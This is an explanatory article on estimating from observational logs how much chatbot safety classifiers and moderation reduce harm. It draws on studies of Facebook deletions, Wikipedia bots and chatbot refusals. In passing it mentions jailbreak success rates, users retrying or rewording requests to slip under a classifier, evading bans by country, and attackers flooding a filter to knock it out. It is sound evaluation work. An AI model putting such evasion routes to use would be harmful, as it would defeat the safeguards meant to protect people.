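# Estimating how much safety classifiers and interventions reduce harm, from observational data

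## Why flagged and unflagged conversations cannot be compared directly

Companies that run chatbots screen conversations with safety classifiers. A safety classifier, usually a separate machine-learning model, reads the user's messages and the chatbot's replies and flags text that is probably harmful. A flag may lead to a block, which stops the content or replaces it. The chatbot's own model may also decline a request without a classifier being involved, which is called a refusal. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design that reviews the practice, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all described how they screen their live products.

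How much harm a safety classifier prevents is a causal question, but the data for answering it are mostly observational logs, in which messages were not blocked at random. Comparing how often harm followed flagged and unflagged conversations can get even the direction of the effect wrong. People who trigger the classifier differ from people who don't. Many of them want something harmful, and the logs do not record intent.

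### From intent to harm

The chain starts with the user's intent, which shapes the prompt that the classifier reads. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a service that hosts AI models for business customers. Its classifiers grade both prompts and answers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm on a four-step scale. If a prompt is graded at a severity the service filters, the user gets an error message instead of an answer. If an answer is already streaming, it stops where the classifier detects the offending passage.

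A flag can have other consequences. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists adding instructions that steer the model's reply, preventing a reply, and warning or terminating accounts with a pattern of violations. On some newer Claude models, a less capable model answers blocked requests instead.

A causal diagram is a drawing in which arrows run from causes to effects. For a chatbot filter it looks roughly like this:

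```
intent → prompt → flag → block → displayed output → next step → harm
prompt → refusal → displayed output
prompt → displayed output
intent → next step
intent → harm
```

"Next step" stands for whatever the user does after reading the screen, such as rephrasing, giving up, trying another chatbot or acting on their intent. Flagged and unflagged conversations cannot be compared directly because two arrows run from intent without passing through the filter. Someone set on defrauding pensioners is more likely to do damage than someone asking about sourdough, whether or not the filter fires, because a determined fraudster can also turn to search engines, forums and other chatbots.

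A conversation can also be flagged for reasons outside the user's control. The checks on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block, according to an Anthropic help page. The developer changes what gets flagged, too. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a deliberately broad biology classifier and later rewrote its rules to allow benign uses. In the first days, asking "What is protein?" was enough to get a user moved to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The users flagged in June and those flagged in September are therefore different groups, even if the public using the chatbot stayed the same.

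An analyst reconstructing this chain from logs will mislabel who got which treatment if they miss either of two details. A developer guide from Anthropic explains that a classifier block and the model's own refusal both carry the stop reason "refusal", and that a second field identifies the classifier responsible. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, logged a switch to the weaker model as a separate event and left the answer text unmarked.

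### Output, behaviour and harm

When a flag leads to a block, it changes what the user sees, almost by definition. But some flags don't lead to blocks. Microsoft lets approved customers run its filter in an "annotate only" mode, described in an earlier edition of its documentation, *Content filtering*, in which the service reports the flag and blocks nothing. A log from such a customer would contain many flags with no change in output, so flag and block are separate variables.

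How users respond to a flag is much harder to predict. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that shows flags to the user and otherwise leaves the conversation untouched. A second AI model audits each exchange, and a small chip under the answer shows whether it found a problem. In a two-week study of 45 frequent chatbot users, nearly all reported greater awareness of AI's potential harms, but this did not necessarily lead to any discernible change in behaviour. Most of the problems the tool checked for were the chatbot's own failings, such as overconfidence and flattery, so the result is weak evidence about users with malicious plans.

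The filter is meant to reduce harm in the world, but there is the least evidence about this outcome. Such harm tends to happen later and off the platform, to people who do not appear in the log. A 2025 safeguards report from Anthropic uses large-scale red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to break the defences, to conclude that the filters substantially raise the time and skill needed to extract potentially harmful information. This is evidence about displayed output under attack. To infer a reduction in harm, we also need an argument about what real attackers do after they are blocked, which red-teaming cannot supply because red-teamers do not intend to hurt anyone.

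### An invented example

In an example with invented numbers, 10,000 of 100,000 conversations are malicious. The classifier flags 60% of the malicious conversations and 2% of the benign ones. The system blocks 80% of flagged conversations and fails to block the rest because of random time-outs. Harm is a single yes-or-no outcome for each conversation. It follows 30% of unblocked malicious conversations and 6% of blocked ones, compared with 1% and 0.2% for benign conversations.

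| Group | Conversations | Harms | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, malicious | 6,000 | 648 | 10.8% |
| Flagged, benign | 1,800 | 6.5 | 0.36% |
| **All flagged** | **7,800** | **654.5** | **8.39%** |
| Unflagged, malicious | 4,000 | 1,200 | 30% |
| Unflagged, benign | 88,200 | 882 | 1% |
| **All unflagged** | **92,200** | **2,082** | **2.26%** |

An analyst who sees only flags and harms finds a harm rate of 8.39% in flagged conversations and 2.26% in unflagged ones, and concludes that the filter almost quadruples harm. Comparing blocked with unblocked conversations does not help much, because the rates of 4.66% and 2.61% still wrongly suggest that blocking increases harm.

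Without the filter, the same 7,800 flagged conversations would have produced 1,800 harms from the malicious ones and 18 from the benign ones, a rate of 23.3%. With the filter on, the rate is 8.4%. The filter's true effect on flagged conversations is therefore a reduction of 14.9 percentage points, which prevents about 1,160 of the 3,900 harms that would otherwise have occurred across all traffic.

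### Where the comparison goes wrong

Statisticians describe the problem with *potential outcomes*, the results that the same case would have under each treatment. For a flagged request for malware, Y(1) is what follows with the filter on, and Y(0) is what would have followed with it off. The log contains only one of the two. The *effect on the treated* is the average of Y(1) − Y(0) among the cases that received the treatment. For the invented filter, those are the flagged conversations, and the effect is −14.9 points. The effect on an average conversation is smaller, because most traffic is harmless to begin with. If the classifier flagged everything, harm would fall by only about 2.5 points across all traffic.

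With these terms the naive gap splits into two parts:

```
naive gap  =  effect on the treated  +  baseline difference
  +6.13    =        −14.92           +       21.05
```

The baseline difference is how much more harm the flagged group would have done than the unflagged group without the filter (23.31% minus 2.26%). More data will not shrink this difference. With a hundred million conversations, the analyst would still get +6.13, only with a more precise estimate.

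Intent produces that baseline difference. It is a *confounder*, a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. Malicious intent makes a chatbot conversation more likely to be flagged and more likely to lead to harm. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, drew the same structure for Facebook comments, with unmeasured confounders affecting both the moderation decision and later behaviour. In a causal diagram, a confounder opens a *back-door path*, a route between treatment and outcome that begins with an arrow into the treatment. Here the path runs from the flag back to the prompt, back to intent, and then forward to harm.

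To block a back-door path, the analyst compares cases that are alike on some variable along it. *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (Huber, 2024) states that the control variables must block every path that enters the treatment through an arrow, and that none of them may be an effect of the treatment. In the invented example, the analyst could easily do this by controlling for intent if the logs recorded it. Among malicious conversations, the harm rate is 10.8% with a flag and 30% without. Among benign ones, it is 0.36% with a flag and 1% without. Weighting the two differences by the shares of malicious and benign conversations in the flagged group gives −14.9 percentage points again.

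The analyst does not strictly need to know what users intended, though, because every back-door path from the flag in the diagram goes through the prompt. An analyst could therefore compare conversations with identical prompts, so long as "prompt" covers everything the classifier read. But this comparison requires *positivity*, or overlap, which means that each kind of case had some chance of receiving each treatment being compared. A chatbot classifier that gives the same text the same score every time will flag all copies of a prompt or none of them, so no unflagged conversation will have the same prompt as a flagged one.

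Comparable conversations are easier to find when chance partly determines which ones receive an intervention. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used public chat logs in which the same model sometimes refused a risky request and sometimes answered it, and tested whether a refusal made users less likely to send another message. For Koala-13b, an open chatbot model, the raw gap between refused and answered conversations was −21 points. After adjustment for the content and riskiness of the prompt, it was −3, which was indistinguishable from zero. The gap shrank because refusals cluster on risky prompts, and people who send those tend to leave early whatever the reply. Adjustment changed the estimate far less for the older GPT-4 models, so the size of the bias in one model can't be assumed to hold for another. The study demonstrates confounding, though its outcome is whether users stay, which is very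 different from harm.

In the invented example the random time-outs restore positivity for the block. They let 1,560 flagged conversations through, and harm followed 23.3% of those, against 4.7% of the blocked ones. The gap of 18.6 points is the true effect of a block on the conversations that received one. (The flag's effect is smaller, at 14.9, because a fifth of flags lead to nothing.)

Real services also have to handle time-outs, and their designs differ. When Microsoft's filter is down or cannot finish in time, the request completes unfiltered, and the response carries an error message that Microsoft tells developers to look for. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a filter that keeps confidential data out of prompts to coding agents and blocks the prompt if the classifier has not replied within ten seconds. A log from the Microsoft design could contain harmful requests that got through by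 accident. A log from the *PolicyGuard* design would instead contain harmless requests blocked by accident, which help measure the burden of false alarms but don't show what an unblocked attacker does. Even with the Microsoft design, a classifier that never finished leaves no flag, so somebody would have to score the text afterwards. Time-outs may also be more common for long texts or at busy hours, in which case they are not random.

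*Identification* means showing that stated assumptions, together with the kind of data available, determine the effect. In the invented example, a log of flags, blocks and harms is enough to determine the block's effect if time-outs occur at random among flagged conversations. An analyst who cannot state such an assumption for a chatbot filter has no reason to call an estimate the filter's effect.

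A *mediator* is a variable through which the treatment affects the outcome. If a flag reduces harm by triggering a block, the block is a mediator. Under Huber's rule, analysts must not control for mediators. For example, comparing only flagged and unflagged conversations that ended with the same text on the screen excludes the effect of the filter's change to that text. The front-door method, however, uses mediators to estimate the treatment's effect when the confounder is unobserved.

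*Exclusion* is the assumption that a variable affects the outcome only through the stated route. A chatbot flag satisfies it if the flag affects harm only by triggering the block. This can fail because, judging by Anthropic's list of consequences, the same flag may also count towards an account warning, and a warned user may behave better or move elsewhere.

Notices raise a similar problem. When a request to one of its newer models trips the safeguards, Anthropic re-runs it on a less capable model and tells the user so. The block can then affect the user's behaviour through both the weaker answer and the knowledge of having hit a filter. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had planned for Fable 5 to give deliberately weakened answers to some requests about AI development without telling the user, on an estimated 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry, the company switched to a visible downgrade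 within days, according to Understanding AI. This was plainly better for users, but it made the notice a second possible cause of any change in their behaviour, alongside the content of the answer.

### Why precision and recall do not settle it

Developers usually grade a classifier by its precision (the share of its flags that are correct) and its recall (the share of harmful cases that it flags). Horta Ribeiro and colleagues note that this is typical for automated moderation systems. The invented classifier has a precision of 77% and a recall of 60%.

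Suppose instead that every user who hits a block gets the same help from another chatbot within the hour, so that harm follows blocked conversations exactly as often as unblocked ones. The filter then prevents no harm, but its precision is still 77% and its recall is still 60%. Both figures measure how well flags match intent, or a rater's guess at intent, while the filter's effect on harm depends on what happens after the flag. A classifier with lower recall could even prevent more harm, if the people it catches cannot get help elsewhere.

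Recall limits the share of harm the filter can prevent, unless the filter also deters people it never flags. The invented classifier flags conversations that would have produced 1,818 of the 3,900 harms, so acting on those flags could prevent at most 47% of the total.

Published figures on deployed filters mostly measure detection. In Anthropic's own evaluation of its Constitutional Classifiers, which *Exstill* summarises, the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a model's safeguards) fell from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals on live traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. The drop in jailbreak success is large and important, but it measures only whether a forbidden answer reaches the user.

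### The case for and against a lottery

The simplest remedy is for the developer to skip the block for a small, randomly chosen share of flagged conversations, then compare harm in that group with harm in the other flagged conversations. Because the choice is random, the user's intent doesn't affect which flagged conversations are blocked, and the developer doesn't need to identify confounders. Software companies routinely run tests like this, called A/B tests.

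Skipping a block means deliberately letting suspected harm through. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues say platforms hesitate to do this because content that stays up may hurt other people, and because malicious users could exploit the randomisation to post what they like. Kireyev adds that experiments on refusals face practical obstacles. A company that builds on someone else's model cannot change how often the model refuses, and nobody can run an experiment on past traffic. He still considers an A/B test, where one is available, the better way to measure effects across a whole population of users.

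In the invented example, if the filter skips a random 1% of flagged conversations (78 of them), about 12 extra harms follow. The estimate then has a margin of error of roughly 9 points either way, which is small enough to distinguish −14.9 from zero. Skipping 10% narrows the margin to about 3 points but leads to about 116 extra harms. Many people would accept the smaller test if the harm were a spam email, especially on a service that already lets requests through unfiltered whenever its classifier runs late, but few would accept it if the harm were a suicide.

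The example also makes a randomised test look more informative than it would be for attacks, because harm follows almost a quarter of its unfiltered cases. The chance that any one flagged biology question leads to an attack is minute. A test of tolerable size would record no attacks in either group, and a test large enough to record one would expose far too many people to harm. Randomising the block is therefore both unacceptable and uninformative for the gravest harms. For moderate harms such as harassment, scams or crude malware, the objection to randomising looks weaker than its proponents tend to assume. Running a filter without measuring it also leaves people unprotected if the filter does not work, and it burdens people with harmless questions, like the person who asked what protein is.

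Some experiments avoid the dilemma by adding an intervention instead of removing protection. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) recruited consenting Reddit users who had posted toxic comments and randomly assigned them either to talk with a chatbot about this behavior or to a control group. The groups did not differ significantly on any measured outcome, including later toxicity, removed comments and suspensions. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, and nobody lost any protection, but the design can only reach people who agree to take part, and a person planning a fraud is unlikely to agree.

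Another way to avoid this problem is to experiment on simulated users. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) took simulated mental-health conversations to the point where they began to turn dangerous, intervened once on the chatbot's message, and continued each conversation both with and without the intervention. The two versions still differed over the next five exchanges, which shows that the intervention had a causal effect on what the chatbot wrote. But simulated users can't be harmed, so the experiment doesn't test whether the intervention reduces harm to real people, which is the last arrow in the diagram.

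The remaining option is to use cases where a deployed system, in ordinary operation, treated near-identical inputs differently for reasons that had little to do with intent. The time-outs are one example. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used another as an instrument: the score at which Facebook's software starts deleting comments. Comments just above and just below that score are nearly the same, but the software is much more likely to delete the ones above it.

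## Comment deletions on Facebook: a score threshold as an instrument

An instrument is something that changes who gets a treatment but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. With a good instrument, an analyst can estimate a treatment's effect without observing the confounder. In the Facebook study, the treatment is the deletion of a comment, the outcome is how people behave afterwards, and the confounder is whatever leads some users to write threatening comments. The instrument is whether a comment's score falls just above or just below the deletion threshold.

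### How an instrument works

An instrument has to satisfy four assumptions. *Relevance* means that the instrument changes how often cases receive the treatment, which the analyst can check in the data. *Independence* means that it shares no cause with the outcome, as would be true of a coin toss. *Exclusion*, as before, means that it affects the outcome only through the treatment. *Monotonicity* means that it never makes treatment more likely for some cases and less likely for others, so if crossing a threshold makes deletion more likely for some comments, it doesn't make deletion less likely for any.

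Suppose 100 users each post a comment that scores just above a deletion threshold, and another 100 each post one just below it. The platform deletes 70 of the comments above the threshold. It also deletes 20 of those below it, because other users reported them. Over the next week, the 100 users above the threshold together break the rules five fewer times than the 100 below it.

By independence, the two groups are alike. About 20 of the users above the threshold would therefore have lost their comment on either side of it, and about 30 would have kept it on either side. Crossing the threshold changed nothing for those 50 people, so by exclusion they can't have contributed to the difference. All five of the missing violations must come from the other 50 users, which works out at 0.1 fewer violations per deletion:

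```
effect per deletion = difference in outcome / difference in share treated
                    = −0.05 / 0.50
                    = −0.10
```

Statisticians call this ratio the *local average treatment effect*. It is local because it covers only the cases whose treatment the instrument changes. It doesn't measure the effect on the 20 users whose comments the platform would have deleted anyway, and those comments may well be the worst ones. The ratio also depends on monotonicity, because if moderators sometimes deleted a comment only because the software had left it up, the effect on its author would enter the ratio with the wrong sign.

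Dividing by the difference in treatment also magnifies errors. If an instrument changes the treatment of only 5% of cases, any difference in outcomes between the groups that the treatment didn't cause becomes 20 times larger in the estimate.

### From a score to an experiment

A classifier's score depends on what the user wrote, and therefore on intent, so it is not an instrument by itself. Someone whose comment scores 0.9 for incitement probably differs from someone whose comment scores 0.3, but users just above and just below the threshold are nearly alike. A *regression discontinuity* therefore compares outcomes between these two groups. The design is *fuzzy* if crossing the threshold changes the chance of treatment without fully determining it. Crossing is then the instrument, and the ratio applies.

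The cutoff on Facebook is fuzzy because other users can report comments that score below the threshold, and other automated systems can exempt comments that score above it. Facebook's software also acts as soon as someone posts, so an analyst can't use variation in how long human moderators take to act, which *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) used on Reddit.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues analysed 412 million public comments that adult users in the United States wrote in English between June and August 2022. A classifier gave each comment a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it was to break Facebook's rules on violence and incitement. Above one threshold, Facebook hides a comment from other people unless they change the default setting to show all comments. Above a higher threshold, Facebook deletes the comment and sends its author a warning. Authors who have recently broken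 the rules also cannot post for 24 hours.

The researchers ran the analysis once for users and once for threads. For each user, they found the first comment that scored within 0.05 of a threshold and followed the user for 7, 14, 21 or 28 days. For each thread, they found the first such comment and followed the rest of the thread. They counted later comments and the "interventions" among them, meaning comments that Facebook hid or deleted.

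Even within 0.05 of the threshold, comments with higher scores tend to be worse. A narrower window would make the two sides more alike but leave fewer comments to compare. The researchers accounted for this with *local linear regression*, which fits a straight line to the outcomes on each side, gives the most weight to comments nearest the threshold, and measures the gap between the two lines at the threshold. They measured the gap in the share of comments that Facebook deleted in the same way. Dividing the first gap by the second gives the effect per deletion.

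### What happened after a deletion

The table lists the main estimates for later interventions. A negative number means that Facebook had to hide or delete fewer comments afterwards.

| Action and group | Change in later interventions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion, first offenders, 7 days | −0.117 | −0.151 to −0.084 |
| Deletion, first offenders, 28 days | −0.192 | −0.291 to −0.092 |
| Deletion, repeat offenders, 28 days | −0.277 | −0.483 to −0.072 |
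| Deletion, threads with up to 20 earlier comments | −0.946 | −1.59 to −0.299 |
| Deletion, longer threads | +2.27 | −3.02 to +7.56 |
| Hiding, first offenders, 7 days | +0.007 | −0.011 to +0.026 |
| Hiding, threads with up to 20 earlier comments | +0.023 | −0.096 to +0.142 |

First offenders just below the deletion threshold averaged 0.23 interventions over the following week, so a reduction of 0.117 is about half of what would otherwise have happened. This is approximate, because the average covers everyone just below the threshold, while the effect covers only users whose treatment the threshold changed. In short threads the average was 1.5 interventions, and a deletion prevented somewhat more than half of them.

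Some of the reduction came from people posting less. First offenders wrote about 4.6 fewer comments in the week after a deletion, compared with an average of 13 just below the threshold. Short threads lost about 13 of the 28 comments that would have followed. In both cases, interventions fell by a larger proportion than comments, so the comments people still wrote also appear to have broken the rules less often.

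Horta Ribeiro and colleagues describe the effect on rule-breaking as long-lasting and the effect on commenting as temporary. The first claim needs care because the outcome is a running total. An effect that held steady at its first-week level would have reached about −0.47 after four weeks, but the estimate is −0.192, and about three-fifths of that had already appeared in the first week. The reduction doesn't seem to reverse, but the later weeks add little to it. This reading is uncertain because the estimates for longer periods rest on fewer users, about 60,000 at 28 days compared with 162,000 at 7 days.

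In longer threads, deletion had no detectable effect, but the interval is wide enough to include a large benefit or a large harm. The null results for hiding comments at Facebook's lower threshold are much more informative. They come from about 723,000 first offenders, and the interval rules out a reduction of more than 0.011 interventions in the first week, less than a tenth of the estimate for deletion.

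### Is the threshold a good instrument?

If users knew their scores and reworded comments to stay below the threshold, the design would be undermined, because users just below it would be more careful than those just above it. Such rewording would produce an unusual cluster of comments just below the threshold. The researchers looked for one and found none.

The researchers also ran a placebo test, repeating the whole analysis with outcomes from before the deletion or hiding, which the intervention could not have affected. If users on either side of the threshold already differed, these estimates would show it. None of the 48 placebo estimates was statistically significant. For first offenders, the placebo estimate for interventions over 7 days was 0.013, compared with the real estimate of −0.117. The main results also changed little when they used slightly wider or narrower windows.

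These checks make independence credible. The harder problem is deciding what the estimate is an estimate of.

A deletion on Facebook comes with a warning. If we define the treatment as the removal of the text alone, the exclusion restriction fails, because crossing the threshold also triggers the warning, which could itself change the author's behaviour. Defining the treatment as removal plus warning makes the restriction plausible, but then we can't separate the effects of the two. For repeat offenders, the treatment also includes a suspension. The researchers left the 24 hours of suspension out of the follow-up period, so the estimate excludes the time when the user couldn't post but includes any later change in behaviour that the suspension caused.

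There is some evidence that the warning matters. Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, ran two randomised trials on the neighbourhood social network Nextdoor, with 100,000 users in each. The first filter hid offensive comments only after someone reported them, and reduced views of such comments by 12%. The second scored posts and comments as soon as people wrote them, and reduced views of offensive posts by 95%. Neither filter changed how often people visited or how much they read or wrote, and neither reduced the amount of offensive content they created. Nextdoor didn't tell people when it hid something they wrote. Grüning and Katsaros think this lack of notice also explains why deletion worked on Facebook and hiding did not.

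This is a reasonable explanation, but neither platform tested it, which would require deleting comments without a warning or hiding them with one. Alternatively, hiding might have a larger effect at a different threshold, as Horta Ribeiro and colleagues point out. The Nextdoor result on offensive writing is also weaker than the sample sizes suggest. Grüning and Katsaros calculate that each trial could reliably detect a change of 0.02 standard deviations. That is tiny for most outcomes, but hardly anyone on Nextdoor writes offensive comments. In the second trial, users wrote an average of 0.002 each, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.05, so the smallest change the trial could reliably detect was about 0.001 per user, or half of all offensive comments. The trial might only just have detected an effect as large as Facebook's.

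The effect of the warning matters for chatbots too. For Fable 5, for example, Anthropic replaced a planned silent downgrade with a visible one. Silently changing an answer resembles hiding a comment, while changing it visibly resembles deleting a comment with a warning. If the warning causes most of the effect on social platforms, silent and visible versions of the same chatbot filter could have quite different effects on what users try next.

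Facebook's two actions are cumulative, so a comment just below the deletion threshold is already hidden. The study therefore compares deletion with hiding, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues note that a comparison with no action might show a larger effect. The null results for hiding suggest that the difference would be small, but those results come from comments with lower scores, and nobody has measured the effect of hiding comments just below the deletion threshold.

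The study also measures its outcome by Facebook's own enforcement. A user who learns which phrases trigger the classifier and keeps threatening people in other words would appear to have reformed. Conversely, the study could understate the reduction if Facebook watched warned users more closely and caught more of what they wrote. Evasion is a less convincing explanation for the results in threads. Interventions in short threads fell by 0.876 even after the researchers excluded the author of the deleted comment, and the remaining participants had received no warning and saw no sign that Facebook had removed anything. The policy's stated purpose is to prevent offline violence, which a count of hidden and deleted comments does not measure.

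Finally, the estimate holds only at the threshold. In the invented chatbot example, the filter's blocks reduce harm by 18.6 points on average, but by 24 points in malicious conversations and only 0.8 in benign ones. Conversations at the threshold are more ambiguous. If half of them were malicious, compared with 77% of all blocked conversations, a regression discontinuity would estimate a reduction of 12.4 points. That estimate would be correct at the threshold and would help a developer decide whether to move it slightly, but it would understate the average effect of the filter's blocks.

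### A filter outage as an instrument

An outage avoids this limitation, because it changes the treatment of every conversation the filter would have blocked. Suppose the invented filter fails completely at random moments while the chatbot keeps answering. The analyst compares conversations that took place with the filter running and with the filter down:

```
                 filter running    filter down    difference
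harm rate            2.74%            3.90%       −1.16 points
share blocked        6.24%            0%          +6.24 points

effect per block = −1.16 / 0.0624 = −18.6 points
```

This is the true value. The analyst needed to know only how often harm occurred and how often the filter blocked something, and needed no record of prompts, flags or intent. Monotonicity holds automatically because an outage never causes the filter to block a conversation. The filter blocks nothing during an outage, so the outage changes the treatment of exactly those conversations that the filter would normally block. The local effect is therefore also the effect on the treated.

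That last step depends on what the filter does when it fails. *PolicyGuard*, the filter for coding agents, blocks a prompt if its classifier takes too long. If the invented filter worked that way, an outage would block everything, so it would change the treatment only of the 94% of conversations that normally get through, most of which are harmless. The same calculation would then give −2.1 points per block, which would be a correct estimate of the effect of blocking those conversations, not the ones the filter normally blocks.

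Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. People may hear that the filter is down, or an attacker may bring it down by flooding it with requests. Suppose 2,000 extra malicious conversations arrive during an outage that would otherwise have covered 100,000. Traffic rises by only 2%, which nobody would notice, but the harm rate during the outage rises from 3.90% to 4.41%, and the ratio goes from −18.6 to −26.8. The filter now looks 44% more effective than it is, because dividing by 0.0624 multiplies an error of half a percentage point by 16.

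The developer can reduce this error by running the classifier afterwards on the text from the outage. In the example, the classifier would have flagged 8.8% of conversations during the outage, compared with 7.8% normally, which suggests that the two periods attracted different users. The analyst can then compare only the conversations that the classifier flagged or would have flagged. Harm followed 24.2% of these during the outage and 8.4% with the filter running. The filter normally blocks 80% of flagged conversations, so the ratio is −19.8 percentage points. This restriction removes most of the error because the newcomers change the mix of users much less among flagged conversations than among all conversations. It works only if the newcomers are about as dangerous as the usual malicious users. If the people who wait for an outage are unusually determined, the estimate will still overstate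 the filter's effect.

An outage also has to be fairly long to be useful. If it covers 1,000 conversations and the analyst compares overall harm rates, the margin of error is about 19 points either way, too wide to distinguish −18.6 from zero. With 10,000 conversations the margin falls to about 6 points, and scoring the text afterwards reduces it to about 4. As with a lottery, outages are useful only for harms that are common and easy to record.

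No published study appears to use outages of a chatbot's safety filter in this way. The nearest precedent is *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013), a study of ClueBot NG, a program that automatically undoes vandalism on the English-language Wikipedia. The bot went down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. During these outages, the typical time before someone undid a bad edit almost doubled. People and other programs eventually undid the edits the bot would have caught, but far more slowly.

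So the bot's main effect was to shorten the time that vandalism stayed up. A chatbot filter has less room for error, because nobody can undo an answer once the user has read it. But chatbot developers have other defences too, such as the model's own refusals and later account bans, and an outage measures only what the filter adds to them. The same filter would therefore seem to prevent much more harm when the model has weak refusals than when it is more cautious.

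Exclusion can also fail during an outage if something other than the filter stops working. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, found that stock trading volume fell significantly when ChatGPT was down, especially for companies that had just released news. They were studying the effect of the chatbot itself, so its absence was the treatment. In a study of the filter, if a fault also takes down part of the chatbot, people's behaviour will change for reasons unrelated to filtering. Harm could then fall even with no protection in place, because the chatbot gives fewer answers.

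One way to detect this is to look at an outcome that the outage shouldn't affect. Sismeiro and Mahmood (2017) studied how a Facebook outage affected visits to news websites, and found no major effect on other kinds of sites, including online shops. That makes it less likely that people had stopped using the internet that day. The equivalent for a chatbot would be a type of harm the filter doesn't screen for. If reports of that harm also rise or fall while the filter is down, something else has changed.

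### Finding instruments in a filter's own rules

A chatbot filter with a score threshold could also support a regression discontinuity like Facebook's, but retries could bias the estimate. Facebook users write a comment once and move on, whereas a blocked chatbot user can reword the request within seconds and keep trying until something gets through. The conversations just below the threshold would then include the most persistent attackers, making the filter look more effective than it is. Using only each user's first attempt would help, much as Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used only each user's first comment near the threshold.

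Researchers can also use a threshold to estimate how a flag affects decisions made by people. TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, studied a system on 23 language editions of Wikipedia that marks suspicious edits with a coloured dot for volunteers to review. The system has three thresholds, for edits that are "maybe damaging", "likely damaging" and "very likely damaging". They compared edits that scored within 0.03 of a threshold and found that a flag made volunteers more likely to undo an edit, particularly one by an established user whom they might otherwise have trusted. Other users were also less likely to reverse a volunteer's decision to undo an edit if the edit had been flagged.

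The edits near each threshold were very different. Volunteers undid about 13% of edits near the lowest threshold and 85% near the highest, where a flag could make little difference. The thresholds also changed over time, as Wikipedia retrained the classifier and users complained, so TeBlunthuis and colleagues had to reconstruct from server logs which threshold was in force at the time of each edit. Anthropic has already rewritten the rules of its biology classifier for Fable 5, so a developer that wants to do this kind of analysis later needs to store each conversation with its exact score and the threshold in force at the time.

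Real filters usually combine several scores. Microsoft's, for example, grades each category of harm separately, so a conversation can be borderline in many ways. Narita and Yata (2021), in *Algorithm is Experiment*, developed a method for such cases. It relies on the fact that an algorithm decides only from its inputs. Once we account for those inputs, its decision can't depend on anything hidden, including what a person intends.

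The method generates many slightly altered copies of each case's inputs. The analyst runs the algorithm on every copy and records the share for which it recommends treatment. If the share is 0 or 1, the case is far from any boundary, so the analyst drops it. If the share is in between, a small difference in the inputs could have changed the decision. The analyst then compares cases with similar shares, using the algorithm's recommendation as the instrument for the treatment they actually received.

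Narita and Yata applied this to US hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the government used a formula to decide which hospitals qualified for relief money. A simple regression implied that each extra million dollars let a hospital take 5.58 more COVID patients. Using eligibility as an instrument without any adjustment gave 3.25 more, because eligible hospitals already differed from ineligible ones. With the adjustment, the estimates ranged from 1.03 to 4.08 *fewer* patients, and Narita and Yata concluded that the money had little or no effect. Using an algorithm's decision as an instrument can therefore be almost as misleading as using no instrument, if the analyst doesn't adjust for the differences between cases that the algorithm responded to.

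To use this method on a chatbot filter, an analyst would have to know the exact blocking rule and be able to run it, which usually only the developer can do. The log would also need to include detailed scores. Microsoft's four severity grades would not be enough, because each grade groups borderline texts with clear-cut ones.

Staged rollouts are another possible source of instruments. When the petition site Change.org introduced a tool that drafts petitions with AI, people in the United States, Great Britain and Canada got full access eleven weeks before people in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) uses this gap to estimate the effect of having access to the tool, whether or not people used it. Dividing that effect, the numerator of the ratio, by the share of people who used the tool would give the effect per use, assuming that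 access affected petitions only through use. A chatbot developer could introduce a filter country by country and do the same analysis, but countries differ systematically, unlike randomly assigned groups, so the analysis would have to account for their separate trends.

Such an instrument may not last. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) attributes the sizable but short-lived drop in output after Italy banned ChatGPT in 2023 to Italians looking for and finding ways around the ban. Within days, being in Italy predicted much less well whether someone could use ChatGPT. Users could similarly avoid a new filter by connecting through a country that doesn't have it yet, and those the filter is meant to stop are presumably the most motivated to do so.

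Where people review flagged conversations, the assignment of reviewers could serve as the instrument. If a company assigns cases at random and some reviewers uphold more blocks than others, a user's chance of being blocked depends partly on which reviewer gets the case. Monotonicity is the weakest assumption, because a reviewer who is strict about weapons may be lenient about fraud.

A developer could also create an instrument without leaving anyone unprotected, by choosing at random between two equally accurate classifiers. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, did this with a selective US university that showed its admissions officers an algorithmic score for each applicant. They built two equally accurate models and chose at random which one's score to display for each of 19,545 applications, so no applicant got a score from a model known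 to be inferior. The two models put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, so chance often determined whether an officer saw a better or a worse score. However, the scores barely affected who got in, which would have made them useless as an instrument for studying the effects of admission.

A filter that blocks automatically would not have this problem, because its score determines the decision. The developer could randomly assign each conversation to one of two equally accurate classifiers and run the other in the background. Each classifier would block some conversations that the other would let through, so comparing the two whole groups would violate monotonicity. But the developer would have both scores for every conversation and could compare only those where the classifiers disagree. Random assignment determines which of these the filter blocks. This would be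 much easier to defend than switching the filter off, because every user would have an equally accurate filter. It would measure the effect of blocking debatable requests, but not the effect of blocking the blatant ones that both classifiers catch.

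## Removals, bans and model updates: comparisons over time

Comparisons over time don't need the treated and untreated users to be alike, because they compare people with their own past. If someone has always wanted to defraud pensioners, that intent is the same in the week before a block and the week after, so it drops out when the analyst subtracts one week from the other:

```
harm before = settled tendency + conditions before
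harm after  = settled tendency + conditions after + effect
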